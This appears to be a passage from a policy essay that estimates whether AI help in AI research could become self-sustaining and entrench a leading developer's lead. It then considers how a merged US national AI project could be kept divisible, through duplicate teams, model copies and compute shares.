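The strongest reason to expect a permanent lead is that AI now helps build its successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Those figures came from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

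These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. People would still have to make decisions and wait for chips to run experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when such help becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps accelerating even with no additional researchers or chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Their calculation follows one improvement around the loop:

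1. Researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient.
2. This adds about 0.065 points to the next model's score on the index.
3. If each point makes research 15% more productive, the better model raises research effort by about 1%.
4. The extra effort eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient.

At 15% per point, each round is therefore as large as the last. Above that, the rounds grow, and below it they fade out.

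Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

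The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one estimate in the paper is ten times. If the higher figure were right and research effort had grown no faster than assumed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. So for now the evidence points slightly against a self-sustaining loop.

The loop is also getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI found that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was recently doubling about every month. Both figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much faster they make discoveries.

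Suppose one developer has twice as many researchers and chips for experiments as another, both expand at the same rate, and neither learns from the other. Without help from AI, the larger developer's algorithms would eventually be twice as efficient as the smaller one's. Under the paper's equations, they would be about 2.6 times as efficient with a loop of 4% per point, and a little over five times as efficient with a loop of 9%. Above the 15% threshold, the gap would never stop growing.

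A leader that keeps its best model to itself gains a further advantage. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about eight points. If each point raises researchers' productivity by 9%, those with the better model would be about twice as productive as those with the open one. If each point raises it by 4%, they would be about 1.4 times as productive.

Acceleration might still stop early. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at the work customers pay for, in which case the leader's research tools would not give it a matching lead in revenue.

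### Splitting a merged project

A national project that merged all American developers would be harder to undo than a contract or a lease. In the best-known American break-up, the government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, the company agreed to a settlement in 1982, and the split took effect in 1984. The split was possible largely because AT&T's local telephone companies already had their own staff, equipment and customers.

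A merged AI project would be hard to split again if it reorganised everyone by task. With all the data specialists in one department and all the chip engineers in another, neither department could build a model alone. To keep a split possible, the project would need at least two complete teams, each able to take a model from the first experiments to release. The disk maker Western Digital worked this way for years after it bought Hitachi's disk business, because China required it to. The arrangement is expensive because the teams duplicate each other's work, and it loses some of the speed that the merger was supposed to bring.

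Models are much easier to divide than telephone networks, because every successor can have a full copy. Each would need the parameters, training code and data, and the records of failed experiments so that it doesn't repeat them. The project would have to update these copies regularly, because a copy from the day of the merger would be far behind the frontier two years later. But each extra copy is another target for spies.

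As AI does more of the research, having a separate research staff may matter less and having copies of the best models may matter more. A successor with few experienced researchers could make up for some of the loss by running thousands of AI researchers. It would need a great deal of compute to do this, and compute, unlike the models, can't be copied.

If a merged project were split up, each successor would need a fixed share of the current compute, along with its own supply contracts, power connections and right to buy new chips. Returning each company's original chips would not be enough. SpaceXAI was using about 10% of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. If the merged project started with all five developers' compute and quadrupled it every year, SpaceXAI's original chips would be 0.6% of the total after two years.

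The law that created the project could dissolve it on a set date unless Congress voted to continue it. The project's leaders would then have to win a vote to keep their power, whereas without an end date they would only have to prevent a vote to end the project. But if a rival state seemed close behind, Congress might renew the project every time.

Even with separate contracts for chips, the successors would all still depend on TSMC's packaging plants.
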